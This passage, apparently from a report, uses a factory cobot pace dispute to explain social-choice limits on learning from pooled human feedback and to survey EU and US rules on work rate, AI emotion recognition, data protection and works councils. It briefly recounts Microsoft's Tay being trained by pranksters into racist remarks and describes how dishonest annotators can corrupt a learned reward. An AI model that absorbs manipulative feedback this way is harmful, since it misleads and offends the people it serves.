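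Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. His theorem covers any procedure that turns people's rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* sets out, no such procedure can meet all of these conditions:

- It works whatever coherent preferences people have.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
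- The group's order of two options depends only on how people order those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

The Borda count fails the condition about pairs of options. Suppose the engineer adds two settings even faster than 56 seconds, and everyone likes them less than the fast pace because the arm starts to drop parts. The workers rank them last, the supervisor ranks them just above slow, and the owner just above medium. With five options, a first place is worth 4 points. Medium now gets 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 points and fast gets 2 + 3 + 4 = 9. By adding options that nobody will use, the engineer has made fast win, even though the workers and the supervisor still prefer medium to fast and nobody's top choice has changed.

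One way around Arrow's theorem is to stop trying to handle every possible set of preferences. In the original table, each party has a favourite pace and likes other speeds less the further they are from it. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. The economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting then produces a consistent ranking. Morreau (2014) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that Condorcet's paradox can arise only when no ordering of the options gives everyone a single peak. The owner who needs a second tester has two peaks, one at each end. Preferences about speed alone will often be single-peaked, but preferences about speed, handover height and the order of the parts together may not be.

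The economists Blackorby and Bossert consider it more promising to go beyond rankings and compare people's well-being. The sum and maximin do this, and Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to them. But Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, argues that this helps less than people had hoped. Even if we could compare both how well off people are and how much they gain or lose, the possible rules would still have to ignore a range of concerns about who gets what. Somebody in the factory also has to make those comparisons. If the owner decides how much harm to a worker's shoulder matters, the rule will be unfair whenever the owner's estimate is.

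### The rule hidden in pooled feedback

A firm that trains one reward on everyone's pooled answers is in effect already using the Borda count, even if nobody chose it. The proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues assumes unlimited data in which people compare every pair of options equally often. The option that wins the largest share of its comparisons then gets the highest reward. If all ten people at the pump maker answer equally often, the slow pace wins 80% of its comparisons, medium 55% and fast 15%, so slow gets the highest reward. If the three groups answer equally often, slow wins 33%, medium 67% and fast 50%, so medium gets the highest reward. With the groups still answering equally often, adding the engineer's two extra settings to the comparisons would raise fast above medium.

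Pooling also loses information about how strongly people feel. Suppose the arm can hold out parts on the right or the left. Six of the eight workers slightly prefer the right, valuing it at 0.6 and the left at 0.5. The other two have bad right wrists and value the left at 1.0 and the right at 0. Added up across all eight workers, the left is worth 5.0 and the right 3.6. But if everyone always picks the side they prefer, the right wins by six votes to two. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can reliably recover the average utility from comparisons like these.

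The software can get a better picture of how much a choice matters to workers when their answers are somewhat inconsistent. If the six barely notice the difference, they might pick the right only 62% of the time, while the two with bad wrists almost always pick the left. The left then gets about 53% of all the answers. If the six are surer of their mild preference and pick the right 88% of the time, the right wins with 66%.

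*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how far the average utility a method achieves can fall below the best possible with knowledge of people's true utilities. If each person answers only one question, and chooses the better option about 99% of the time when the gap in utility is as large as it can be, then in some cases no method can achieve more than about 40% of the best average. The usual method of training language models can do much worse when the model must also stay close to its original behaviour. A cobot that may depart only slightly from its supplier's default settings could have a similar problem.

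An alternative called Nash learning has the best possible guarantee in their analysis. It looks for a mix of options that no other mix would beat in a vote. In the original pump example, that mix is the medium pace all the time, and in the version with Condorcet's paradox it is each pace a third of the time.

These results describe the worst possible populations, so they don't predict the loss at any particular factory. They show that asking more people the same kind of question won't necessarily fix the problem. The pump maker has an advantage over a company with millions of anonymous users because it could ask the two workers about their wrists.

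### A minority that keeps losing

The eight workers agree about pace, but they could still disagree about many smaller choices, such as whether the robot should bring the next part closer or more quietly. A firm could estimate how much weight each worker gives these features and use the average weights for every choice. In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) study what happens to minorities when a group uses one such rule repeatedly.

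They treat a person's weights as an arrow whose direction shows how that person trades one feature for another. Suppose five workers' arrows point one way and the other three workers' arrows point almost the opposite way, 170 degrees apart. With the ordinary average, the arm would side with the five in about 92% of choices between two movements and with the three in only 13%. (One choice can please or displease both groups, so the figures don't add up to 100%.)

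Baharav and colleagues propose averaging the angles between the arrows instead. The arm's choices would then match those of the five about 65% of the time and those of the three about 41%. They proved that if the options vary evenly in all directions, every group gets at least its proportional share of agreement in the long run, which here is 37.5% for the three.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, since a coin toss would agree with the three workers half the time. It also matters only when people disagree sharply. In three real preference datasets, people's preferences were similar enough that the ordinary average was also proportional, and the methods' results differed only after the researchers selected data with more disagreement.

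### When people misreport what they want

The example so far assumes that everyone reports their utilities honestly. With equal group weights, the medium pace wins by 2.1 to 1.8, and the owner gets a utility of 0.4. An owner who knows the other parties' numbers can do better by reporting a utility of 0 for the medium pace. The medium pace's total then falls to 1.7, so the fast pace wins with 1.8 and the owner gets 1.0.

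The workers now have the pace they like least, but they can exaggerate too. If they report 1.0 for the medium pace instead of 0.7, its total rises to 2.0 and it wins again. The owner can't respond because they have already given medium the lowest possible score and fast the highest.

The arm again runs at the pace honest answers would have produced, but the firm's records now wrongly show that the workers don't mind whether it runs at the slow or the medium pace. If the firm later decides to count each person equally, these records would give medium 9.0 and slow 8.2, so the arm would run at the medium pace. The workers' exaggeration once protected them, but here it would lose them the slow pace, their favourite, which they would have got with honest answers.

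People can exaggerate their preferences without lying outright. An owner who tells a meeting that anything below 480 pumps "isn't worth doing" is reporting a utility of 0 for the medium pace, and people on both sides of a negotiation talk like this. But exaggerating can backfire. Without the supervisor, the owner's false report would leave slow and fast tied at 1.0, and a coin toss could then pick the slow pace, which is the worst one for the owner.

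Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that under any rule without an element of chance, either one person dictates the outcome or someone will sometimes gain by acting against their true preferences. The theorem applies when at least three outcomes are possible, people may have any preferences and misleading others carries no penalty. In 1978 he extended the result to rules that use chance. The only such rules under which nobody can gain this way are lotteries over procedures that each either let one person choose from a menu or limit the outcome to two options.

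*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) showed that these theorems apply to robots that learn from several people. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) found that, in the worst case, a single dishonest person can almost completely ruin the result of an existing learning method. In the paper's example, the person pretends to care greatly about a feature that doesn't matter to anyone. With three parties, a rule under which no one can gain by lying can't guarantee more than a third of the best possible total benefit.

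Another rule is to draw lots. Each shift, the firm could pick one of the three groups at random and run the arm at the pace that group asks for. No group gains by lying, because its request matters only if it is picked, and then it gets the pace it asked for. On average, the workers would get a utility of 0.57, the supervisor 0.67 and the owner 0.47. The total of 1.7 is about 81% of the 2.1 from always running at the medium pace, which is well above the worst case. Wojtowicz and colleagues likewise found only limited losses from such lotteries in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and moral dilemmas. However, workers would find out how hard a shift was going to be only when it started.

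Taking the median is more practical when preferences are single-peaked. Each group names its ideal pace, and the arm runs at the middle one. If the owner already wants the fastest pace, naming an even faster one won't change the median. Kleine Buening and colleagues build on this idea with a method that estimates how much each person cares about every feature, then takes the median for each feature separately. The method removes most of the incentive to lie if people answer enough questions, and its results improve as more people take part.

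The guarantee assumes that the system can adjust each feature independently. At the pump bench it can't, because the arm reduces strain by taking longer, so no setting combines the lowest strain with the shortest cycle. The assumption therefore fails for the two features in dispute. The guarantee would also be of little use with only three parties.

A firm that kept its aggregation rule secret to prevent strategic answers would stop only the workers from using the rule to their advantage, because the owner or engineer who chose it already knows it. "Annotators are strategic agents once they understand the aggregation rule", according to the survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026).

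### Learning from people's own work

Gibbard's theorem assumes that people lose nothing by misleading others. But a worker who has to work at a pace they wouldn't otherwise choose to mislead the robot does lose something, and researchers studying multi-principal assistance games examine whether that loss can keep people honest.

In an ordinary assistance game, a robot helps one person without knowing at first what that person wants. Both do well when the robot learns the right goal, so the person has good reason to teach it accurately. In a multi-principal game, the robot helps several people and tries to maximise, for example, the sum of their rewards. Each person cares only about their own reward and may therefore mislead the robot about what they want.

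Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, a second paper with the same main title, studied a version with two phases. People first do some work themselves and earn rewards from it while the robot watches. Then the robot acts for all of them. Each person tries to maximise

β × (reward from own work) + (reward from the robot's work)

where β is how much their own work matters to them compared with the robot's. Misleading the robot can gain a person at most M, the highest possible reward. It costs them at least β × γ, where γ is the smallest gap between anyone's best option and their next best. If β is larger than M/γ, lying never pays, whatever the others do and whatever rule the robot uses. In the pump example, M is 1 and the smallest gap is the supervisor's 0.2, so β has to be above 5.

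A factory would rarely meet this condition. Suppose the owner has already misreported, and the workers want to prevent the fast pace by pretending that medium is their favourite. They work at the medium pace while the robot watches, and each loses 0.3 a shift. If the pretence succeeds, each gains 0.7 on every later shift, or 700 over 1,000 later shifts. Honesty would therefore be better for them only if the robot watched for more than 2,333 shifts, or over ten years. A firm is more likely to let it watch for twenty shifts, in which case each worker would lose 6.

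The supervisor and the owner don't take parts from the arm, so they lose nothing by misreporting their preferences. Workers get much of their reward from wages and from pleasing their supervisor, not from working at the pace they like. If the supervisor praises fast workers while the robot is learning, a worker may gain by hurrying even before the robot takes over.

A smaller β still reduces the incentive to vote strategically. Fickinger and colleagues analysed a vote with three voters and three options. A third of possible preferences gave someone a reason to vote strategically when voting had no direct consequences for the voter, but only a ninth did when people's own choices mattered as much to them as the final outcome. In a simulation on a small grid, however, a strategic person became honest only when β was above about 100.

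Fickinger and colleagues give Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, as an example of a system that learned from people who lost nothing by lying. Within 24 hours, pranksters had trained it to make racist remarks. The researchers suggest that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such remarks would have had consequences. At a factory, though, workers may be less honest when a boss can see their answers.

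Even when people show their preferences honestly, a robot can miss the best compromise. Without the supervisor, the workers' and owner's utilities add up to 1.0 for slow, 1.1 for medium and 1.0 for fast. The workers would demonstrate the slow pace and the owner would ask for the fast one, so a robot that learned only their favourites would have no evidence for medium. Fickinger and colleagues propose having people choose repeatedly but get what they choose only if they haven't chosen it before, which also reveals their second and third choices. At the bench, a worker might use a different pace on each of three days. That would reveal the order of the workers' preferences, but not how much worse the third pace was than the second.

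### Limits and guaranteed minimums

The firm can also restrict the options before it applies any rule. With the weights that favour the owner, the fast pace wins with 0.86. But its strain score is 5, so an ergonomic limit of 4, set by the firm or by law, would exclude it. The arm would then run at the medium pace, which gets 0.55 against 0.14 for slow. The limit protects the workers from the worst result but gives them no more influence over the choice among the remaining speeds, which the owner's preference still decides.

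Wojtowicz and colleagues examine another protection, a minimum utility for each person. If the pump maker guarantees the workers at least 0.7, the rule again excludes the fast pace and selects the medium one. They show that such a guarantee has the same effect as giving extra weight to whoever needs the protection. Here, that means raising the workers' weight from 0.1 to about 0.54 and leaving the others unchanged. In data on people's preferences between chatbot answers, stricter minimums lowered average welfare, mostly because protecting a small number of people made everyone else worse off.

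A minimum based on reported utility is easier to manipulate than a limit on measured strain. If the workers report 0.6 for the medium pace instead of 0.7, only the slow pace meets the minimum, and the arm has to run slowly. But reported utility can reflect an old injury that a posture score misses.

The choice of weights and minimums concentrates power "in whoever sets them", Wojtowicz and colleagues write, and they leave open who that should be.

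## What law and public policy already settle

Public authorities have already set some of the limits within which the pump maker chooses a pace, and the European Union has also published a view of what factory technology should be for. The European Commission's policy brief *Industry 5.0* (2021) favours adapting production to workers' needs over making workers adapt to each new machine. *Industry 5.0* (2021), a summary by the electronics industry association AENEAS, highlights the aim of placing workers' wellbeing at the centre of production. *DG R&I publish Industry 5.0*, from the European regional network ERRIN, describes a move "from a shareholder to a stakeholder perspective".

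By that standard, the gentle setting looks better than the fast one. But the brief sets three goals for industry (to be human-centric, sustainable and resilient) and gives no rule for choosing between them. An owner could argue that the fast setting makes the firm more resilient, because earning €160 more a shift gives it more money to draw on when a supplier fails. Calling workers stakeholders means their interests count, but doesn't settle how much weight they get against the owner's. Fant-Male and Pieters expect tensions once firms try to put Industry 5.0 into practice.

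The follow-up has been voluntary. In December 2021 an expert group published its own brief, and the Commission launched an award for EU-funded projects that serve the three goals, according to SwissCore's *Industry 5.0*. A "community of practice" then ran a pilot phase in 2023 and 2024. In March 2026 its members saw a prototype of a tool that organisations can use to assess themselves against each goal, according to the European Commission's *Industry 5.0* web page. If the pump maker used such a tool, it might learn that the gentle setting scores higher for workers and lower for resilience, but it would still have to decide which setting to use.

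### A work rate that the machine determines

Binding law is more specific about pace. Directive 89/391, the EU's basic workplace safety law since 1989, requires employers to follow principles that include "adapting the work to the individual", particularly with the aim of "alleviating monotonous work and work at a predetermined work-rate". Employers must also consult workers or their representatives about how new technology will affect health and safety.

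Manufacturers have a similar duty when they design a machine. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires them to reduce discomfort, fatigue and physical and psychological stress "to the minimum possible". They must take into account at least seven ergonomic principles, including "avoiding a machine-determined work rate". The regulation will apply from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). That directive contains the same work-rate principle and already covers cobots on sale today.

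A learning robot can make a work rate machine-determined without making it predetermined. An arm that delivers a set of parts every 56.25 seconds all year works at a rate that is both, since someone fixed it in advance and the machine imposes it. If the arm instead speeds up or slows down every few minutes to get the most output, nobody knows the rate in advance, but the machine still determines it. A manufacturer therefore can't satisfy the principle just by making the pace vary. If a supervisor types in the 56.25 seconds, the supplier could argue that the firm determines the rate and the machine only carries it out, but the employer's duty under Directive 89/391 would still apply.

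The European Commission's *Guidance on the application of the essential health and safety requirements* (2015), written for the older directive, suggests that it isn't enough for an arm to learn its pace from the worker. It quotes a technical standard according to which "the individual should be allowed full control of his work rate", and calls letting a machine impose its rate "a common mistake". On that reading, a pace the worker chose months ago remains the worker's own only if the worker can still change it. A pace learned from the pooled answers of two shifts is harder to defend, because no individual worker chose it.

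The guidance also recommends letting people adjust their posture, working height and reaching distance, and start and stop the machine easily. These are close to the settings in dispute at the pump bench. The guidance recommends adjustable equipment to accommodate differences in body size. Where dimensions are fixed, designers should plan reaches for people with short arms (the 5th percentile) and leg room for people with long legs (the 95th). If an engineer set one handover point for the average worker, about half the workers would have to stretch. Designers should also count mental effort as part of the work rate. If the firm asks the pump worker to check each housing for scratches as well, the rate rises even though the number of pumps stays the same.

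Yet machine-paced lines remain common and legal. The guidance isn't binding, and it illustrates a high work rate with a picture of people packing fruit at a conveyor belt. Manufacturers must take the principle "into account" and reduce stress as far as possible, but what is possible is open to argument. If the state of the art doesn't allow a machine to meet every objective, the regulation requires it to come as close as it can.

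The duty also concerns the machine's design, not how a supervisor runs it. A supplier could comply by fitting a dial that lets the worker set the pace, but a supervisor could then post a target of 480 pumps that leaves the worker little freedom to turn it. The regulation also requires a stop control at each workstation, but it doesn't prevent a firm from complaining about how often someone uses it.

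The pump maker may itself have the manufacturer's duties, because a firm that builds machinery for its own use counts as a manufacturer under the regulation. A firm that buys an arm, a gripper and learning software and combines them into a working cell could therefore have to show that it considered the ergonomic principles.

### What the robot may learn, and how fast it may move

The European Union's Machinery Regulation has rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", meaning behaviour that changes after they leave the supplier. Such a machine must stay within "its defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct it at any time to keep it safe. Neither the machine nor the people teaching it may change a setting if the change could create a hazard. The manufacturer must consider in advance which hazards the intended learning could produce.

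Suppose the arm learns to hold parts further out because the worker leans forward to grab them. The arm is still inside its movement space and nobody is in immediate danger, but the regulation defines a hazard as a potential source of "injury or damage to health", which seems broad enough to include a shoulder that wears out over two years. A careful manufacturer would therefore limit how far the handover point can drift, whatever the worker's behaviour suggests. If an authority required such a limit, the law would be protecting the worker's interest even where it conflicts with what the worker appears to prefer.

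The robot must also communicate what it is going to do and why, in a way people can understand. This could help with an arm that gets a tenth of a second faster each week. However, the rule's wording is "planned actions", and a manufacturer might satisfy it with a light that shows where the arm will move next, without disclosing that the pace has changed since January.

Engineers commonly use the international standard ISO 10218 to show that a robot is safe. Its 2025 edition took in the limits for cobots from ISO/TS 15066. For an arm that may bump into someone, the older document gives a formula for the highest speed:

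v = F / √(μ × k)

F is the greatest force the body part should take in a brief collision, and k is its stiffness. The term μ combines the mass of the body part, m₁, with the effective mass of the arm, m₂, as 1 / (1/m₁ + 1/m₂). For a hand, F is 280 newtons, k is 75,000 newtons per metre and m₁ is 0.6 kilograms. If the arm's effective mass is 11 kilograms, μ is about 0.57 and the arm may move at up to 1.4 metres a second. The chest is softer (25,000 newtons per metre) but belongs to a much heavier part of the body (40 kilograms), and the same force gives a limit of about 0.6 metres a second.

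These limits affect the cycle time, because an arm that could hit someone's chest has to move slowly. But the formula has no term for how often the arm moves. It would give the same result for the fast and slow robots in the tile experiment, because they differed only in how long they waited. A pump maker could halve the wait between parts and still comply. Complying with ISO 10218 is good evidence that an arm won't injure someone by hitting them, but not that 1,800 reaches a shift are acceptable or that the worker wants to make one every 15 seconds.

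### Stress readings and the ban on emotion recognition

PRO-MIND, the laboratory system that adjusts a robot's speed to the worker's heartbeat and movements, raises a different legal problem. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's original 2021 proposal did not include this ban, according to Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (2025). The law firm Freshfields attributes the ban partly to the imbalance of power between employers and workers.

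The ban doesn't cover physical states such as pain and fatigue. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) gives the example of a system that detects fatigue in pilots or drivers and warns them. Stress is harder to classify because it is partly physical and partly a feeling. The Commission's guidelines on the ban interpret the safety exception narrowly, rule out general monitoring of stress levels at work, and treat a system for detecting burnout as prohibited.

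A factory that installed PRO-MIND would therefore run a serious legal risk. It could argue that slowing the arm protects a stressed worker, but the system is also meant to raise productivity, and it speeds the arm up when the worker seems calm. The guidelines don't bind the courts, which might decide otherwise. The maximum fine for a small or medium-sized firm is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is lower. If the pump maker has a turnover of €20 million, its maximum fine is €1.4 million, more than twenty times the price of its robot cell. The laboratory experiment is different because the Act exempts systems built solely for research.

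Whether the ban applies also depends on how the engineer writes the software. The Act's definition of AI leaves out programs that follow only rules written by people. The part of PRO-MIND that compares one average heartbeat interval with the previous one may be such a program, while the camera software that recognises frantic movements probably isn't. An engineer could build two robot arms that react in the same way to a worker's chest strap, one with thresholds set by hand and the other with thresholds learned from data, and only the second might fall under the ban.

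Freshfields adds that, in the Commission's view, the ban covers inferring intentions as well as emotions. Taken literally, this could affect a cobot that watches a worker's hand to predict which part the worker will reach for. Banning that would be an odd way to protect workers from intrusion into their feelings. Using the prediction to stop the arm before a hand arrives is a safety function, but a supplier that uses it only to hand over parts sooner can't rely on the safety exception.

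A robot arm could respond to safer signals that a worker is struggling, such as posture, a reach that slows with tiredness, or the press of a button marked "slower". The button doesn't require the robot to infer anything about the worker's mind, and the Turin experiment suggests that people like having one.

### When software allocates or monitors work

The AI Act allows other uses of AI at work but classes some as high-risk. Fant-Male and Pieters point to the high-risk category for systems that "allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics", or that monitor and evaluate people's performance and behaviour. Suppliers must document these systems, manage their risks and make human oversight possible. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using one.

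These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Since August 2026, however, a firm that lawfully uses emotion recognition, for instance for a medical reason, has had to tell the people exposed to it.

Whether a learning cobot falls into the high-risk category depends on what the system is for. If software gives the heavy housings to the robot when a particular worker is tired, it allocates tasks based on individual behaviour. If the arm only waits until the worker reaches for the next part, it hardly evaluates anyone. An arm that stores each worker's preferred pace is somewhere in between. The supplier might describe this as a comfort feature, but a supervisor who ranks workers by their settings is using it to evaluate performance.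 A firm that changes the system's purpose in this way may also take on the supplier's duties.

An AI system can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a machine. The 2026 amendments exclude systems that firms use solely for "performance optimisation", convenience and similar purposes, as long as a failure wouldn't endanger anyone's health or safety. Software that learns the pump worker's pace would probably qualify for this exclusion if a separate controller limits the arm's speed. The supplier would say that the software can, at worst, choose an annoying pace. A doctor might answer that an annoying pace endangers health if it continues for years, and the text doesn't specify how quickly the harm has to appear.

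The amendments move the detailed requirements for safety components in machines from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an annotated copy of the text, the Commission must write these requirements so that they apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk body, notes that lawmakers meant to reorganise the duties rather than remove them, but that the result will depend on what the Commission writes.

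The move could, oddly, give workers a weaker right to be told about a stress reader sold as a safety device than about the same reader sold as a monitoring tool. If the reader is a safety component, most of the AI Act no longer applies to it, including, if the text is interpreted literally, the employer's duty to inform workers. A court could well reject this interpretation for a system used for both safety and monitoring, and the Commission could close the gap in its new requirements.

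Existing models will also be exempt from the new duties for some time. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, a supplier that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk model before the deadline can keep selling that model under the old conditions until it significantly changes the design. A cobot model that monitors performance and first went on sale in November 2027 could therefore reach factories in 2030 without meeting the requirements. It is unclear from the text whether a robot that has since learned to behave differently still has the same design.

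Even where the duty to inform applies in full, it only requires the firm to tell the pump worker that a high-risk system will be in use. Whether the worker can object depends on other laws, such as national rules on works councils.

### Consent given to an employer

Workers' consent doesn't lift the ban on emotion recognition, which has no exception for consent. Consent is also a weak basis under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, because it counts only if people give it freely and can refuse without suffering for it. The European Data Protection Board considers this unlikely in most cases where an employer is asking. Fant-Male and Pieters raise the same concern about personalised cobots, since a worker may feel pressure to agree, especially where sharing data makes the work more efficient.

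Suppose the pump maker asks its eight workers to wear a chest strap. The arm adapts to those who agree and runs at 56 seconds per pump for those who don't. Six agree. The two who refuse get the harder pace, and the supervisor knows who they are. The six workers' consent would be hard to call free, since they could see what would happen if they refused. The firm could improve this by giving everyone a dial with the same range of speeds, so that the strap only saves people from turning it by hand. But the firm would then struggle to explain why it needs the heartbeat data.

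The GDPR sets stricter conditions for health data, and heartbeat readings used to detect stress probably count as health data. Without valid consent, the firm would need another legal ground, such as employment or safety law making the processing necessary. It would struggle to show that necessity when a button does the same job.

Ordinary preference data raises fewer problems, but the GDPR still protects it if the firm can link it to a person. Workers can ask for a copy of their data, so the early-shift worker could find out that the software puts a point of strain at four seconds. Manufacturing workers have asked for such access, and for strict security, in surveys that Fant-Male and Pieters cite. The same review describes research systems that plan work schedules or rest breaks from a person's age, gender and weight, one of which explicitly gives older workers priority. The researchers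 meant well, but a firm that copied them would be profiling people by characteristics that discrimination law protects. A 55-year-old who likes a brisk pace might get a slow arm because of their age. Learning from that person's own choices would avoid this mistake, but the firm would have to collect more data about their behaviour.

### Warehouse quotas in California and New York

Some American states regulate work quotas rather than machines. California's warehouse quota law (AB 701) took effect in 2022, and New York's Warehouse Worker Protection Act followed in 2023. Both apply to employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state. Employers must give workers a written description of any quota and of what may happen if they miss it. They can't enforce a quota that would prevent workers from taking meal and rest breaks or using the toilet. Workers can also ask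 for records of their own work speed.

A rule like this would immediately affect the pump bench. A shift has 27,000 seconds of working time, and 480 pumps at the fast setting take 26,880 of them, which leaves two minutes. A worker who spends ten minutes in the toilet can finish only 471 pumps, so the firm couldn't discipline the worker for missing the other nine. It could keep the fast setting, but it would need a lower target or someone to fill in.

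These laws cover only warehouses, however, and the pump bench is in a factory. They also set no maximum pace, so an employer can demand a grueling rate as long as it writes the rate down, allows breaks and follows the safety rules. Even in a warehouse, the laws would fit a learning robot poorly, because they define a quota as a required speed or amount of work that workers can be punished for missing. An arm that presents the next part a little sooner each week raises the pace without setting a target for workers to miss.

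Warehouse quota laws mainly help workers by requiring employers to disclose quotas, and even that has been difficult to enforce. In 2024, California's labour commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon appealed, arguing that it has no fixed quotas. The commissioner said the law was meant to cover systems that compare workers with their colleagues. If that view holds, a firm couldn't avoid the law by having software set targets based on other workers' output.

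New York's later Warehouse Worker Injury Reduction Act addresses strain more directly. Since June 2025, it has required large warehouse employers to have an ergonomist examine jobs for risks, including a rapid pace, and to reduce those risks. This is closer to what the pump worker would need, because the worker doesn't have to prove that a particular speed caused an injury before anyone examines the job.

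### European plans for algorithmic management

The EU's Platform Work Directive already regulates algorithmic management, but only for people who work through digital platforms, such as couriers and drivers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. The directive forbids platforms to process data on workers' emotional or psychological state, or to use automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on their employees. A courier whose app sets the pace of deliveries therefore has explicit protection against such pressure, while the person at the pump bench has to rely on a combination of more general laws.

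The European Parliament has asked the Commission to propose a law on algorithmic management for workplaces in general. According to industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, the European Trade Union Confederation wants binding rules because its members report intrusive surveillance, opaque decisions and more intense work. Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work, European Commission keeps its intentions vague* reports that the Commission's reply to Parliament repeated a commitment to respond with a legislative act but said little about the content.

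New EU rules on AI at work would probably come through the Quality Jobs Act. The Commission first consulted employers' organisations and unions about the act in December 2025 (Agence Europe, *AI at work, health, subcontracting*). It began a second round on 20 July 2026, with algorithmic management and AI at work among five priority areas (European Commission, *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act*, 2026). The public could comment until 29 September (Europalov, *(Under forberedelse) Quality Jobs Act*, 2026). Angene, in *The EU Quality Jobs Act* (2026), expected a proposal before the end of the year but did not yet know whether it would be one directive or several. Pape, in the European Parliament briefing *Towards a quality jobs act* (2026), left open whether the Commission would propose new measures in all five areas.

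The German employers' confederation BDA opposes further rules. In *Competitive companies create quality jobs* (2026), it argues that EU and national laws already regulate AI and algorithmic management at work, and that good jobs come from competitive companies. The first point is largely right, since a cobot that reads workers' stress has to comply with safety, machinery, AI and privacy law, and a small pump maker would struggle to work out how these fit together. But these laws may not cover the dispute. If the robot reads no emotions, stores no names and never hits anyone, the firm can run it on the fast setting and still comply with most of them. That leaves the older rules on work rate, which are short, general and open to interpretation.

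A new law could make them more precise, for example by requiring firms to tell workers when software changes the pace, or to let a person review the change. Parliament and the member states' governments would have to agree on it first, and if it is a directive, each country then usually gets about two years to adapt its own law. Workers at a pump bench would be unlikely to benefit before 2029.

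## How workers and firms share the decision

Workers don't have to wait for a new European law to get a say over a robot. Unions bargain over new machines, elected works councils negotiate with employers, and some researchers design robot jobs together with the people who will do them. These arrangements give workers very different amounts of power. Suppose the pump maker wants to switch the arm from the gentle setting to the fast one:

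| What workers have | What the firm must do |
|---|---|
| Information | Tell the workers about the change |
| Consultation | Ask for their views and consider them, after which it may go ahead anyway |
| Consent | Get the agreement of the workers or their representatives, or persuade an arbitrator |
| Direct control | Leave the choice to the worker at the bench, who has a dial |

A right to consent protects whichever setting the robot arm already has. If the arm runs on the gentle setting, the workers can block a switch to the fast one. But if it arrives on the fast setting and any change needs both sides' agreement, the owner can block a slower one. Workers therefore gain most from this right if they have it before the firm installs the robot.

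When a worker can adjust the robot directly, such as with a dial, the change takes effect immediately and doesn't require a meeting. But a dial lets one worker control only one setting. It doesn't let workers change the daily target or decide which data the firm keeps.

### What a German works council can block

In Germany, employees can elect a works council in any workplace with at least five permanent employees, and the Works Constitution Act gives the council more say over some decisions than others.

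Under section 90, an employer has to inform the council in good time about planned equipment and work processes, including any use of AI, and discuss the effects on employees. It can then go ahead without the council's approval. Section 87, however, requires the council's consent for technical devices that monitor employees' behaviour or performance. German courts apply this to equipment capable of such monitoring, even if the employer doesn't plan to use it that way. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair makes a binding decision.

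A pump arm that learns a worker's pace records about 1,800 timings a shift, so the firm could easily use it to monitor performance. The council could agree to the arm on condition that the software deletes the timings after each shift. The council could also try to bargain for a slower pace, but the firm might refuse and take only the data question to the committee. An arm with a fixed program that records nothing may need no consent under this rule, even if it runs at the same 56 seconds per pump. Workers can therefore have more leverage over a robot that learns from them than over one with a fixed program, which gives a firm that wants to avoid the negotiation a reason to buy the fixed-program robot.

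Section 87 also gives the council a say in how the firm carries out its health and safety duties, which could bring the pace back into the discussion. Section 91 goes further by letting the council demand that the employer prevent, reduce or compensate for a special burden on workers, if the change that causes it obviously contradicts established ergonomic knowledge. The word "obviously" makes this test hard to meet. The fast setting's strain score of 5 would help the council's case, because RULA's guidance for that score is to investigate and make changes soon, but the firm could answer that people in many factories work in similar postures. Even if the council won, it might get only compensation, such as extra breaks, while the arm kept its pace.

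The economists Filippo Belloc, Gabriel Burdin and Fabio Landini found in survey data that European workplaces with employee representatives were more likely to use robots. Representatives may make workers more willing to accept robots, or may raise wages and so give owners more reason to automate. Successful firms may also be more likely to have both representatives and robots. The finding is therefore weak evidence that representation encourages the use of robots, but it does count against any worry among owners that representatives generally keep robots out. It doesn't show whether the robots run at a pace that workers like.

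### The Hyundai dispute of 2026

In January 2026 Hyundai Motor Group announced that Atlas, a humanoid robot made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, would start work at a plant in the US state of Georgia in 2028 and later at other factories. Hyundai's shares rose to record highs. The union at Hyundai Motor, South Korea's largest carmaker, has about 40,000 members. It told them in a letter that the robots would bring "employment shocks" and that "not a single robot using new technology" would enter the workplace without a labour-management agreement, according to ARY News' *Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan* (2026).

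That was a claim to a right of consent. In the wage talks that began in May, the union demanded "guaranteed employment and working conditions related to AI" (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*). It also wanted higher pay, larger bonuses, a later retirement age and more hiring.

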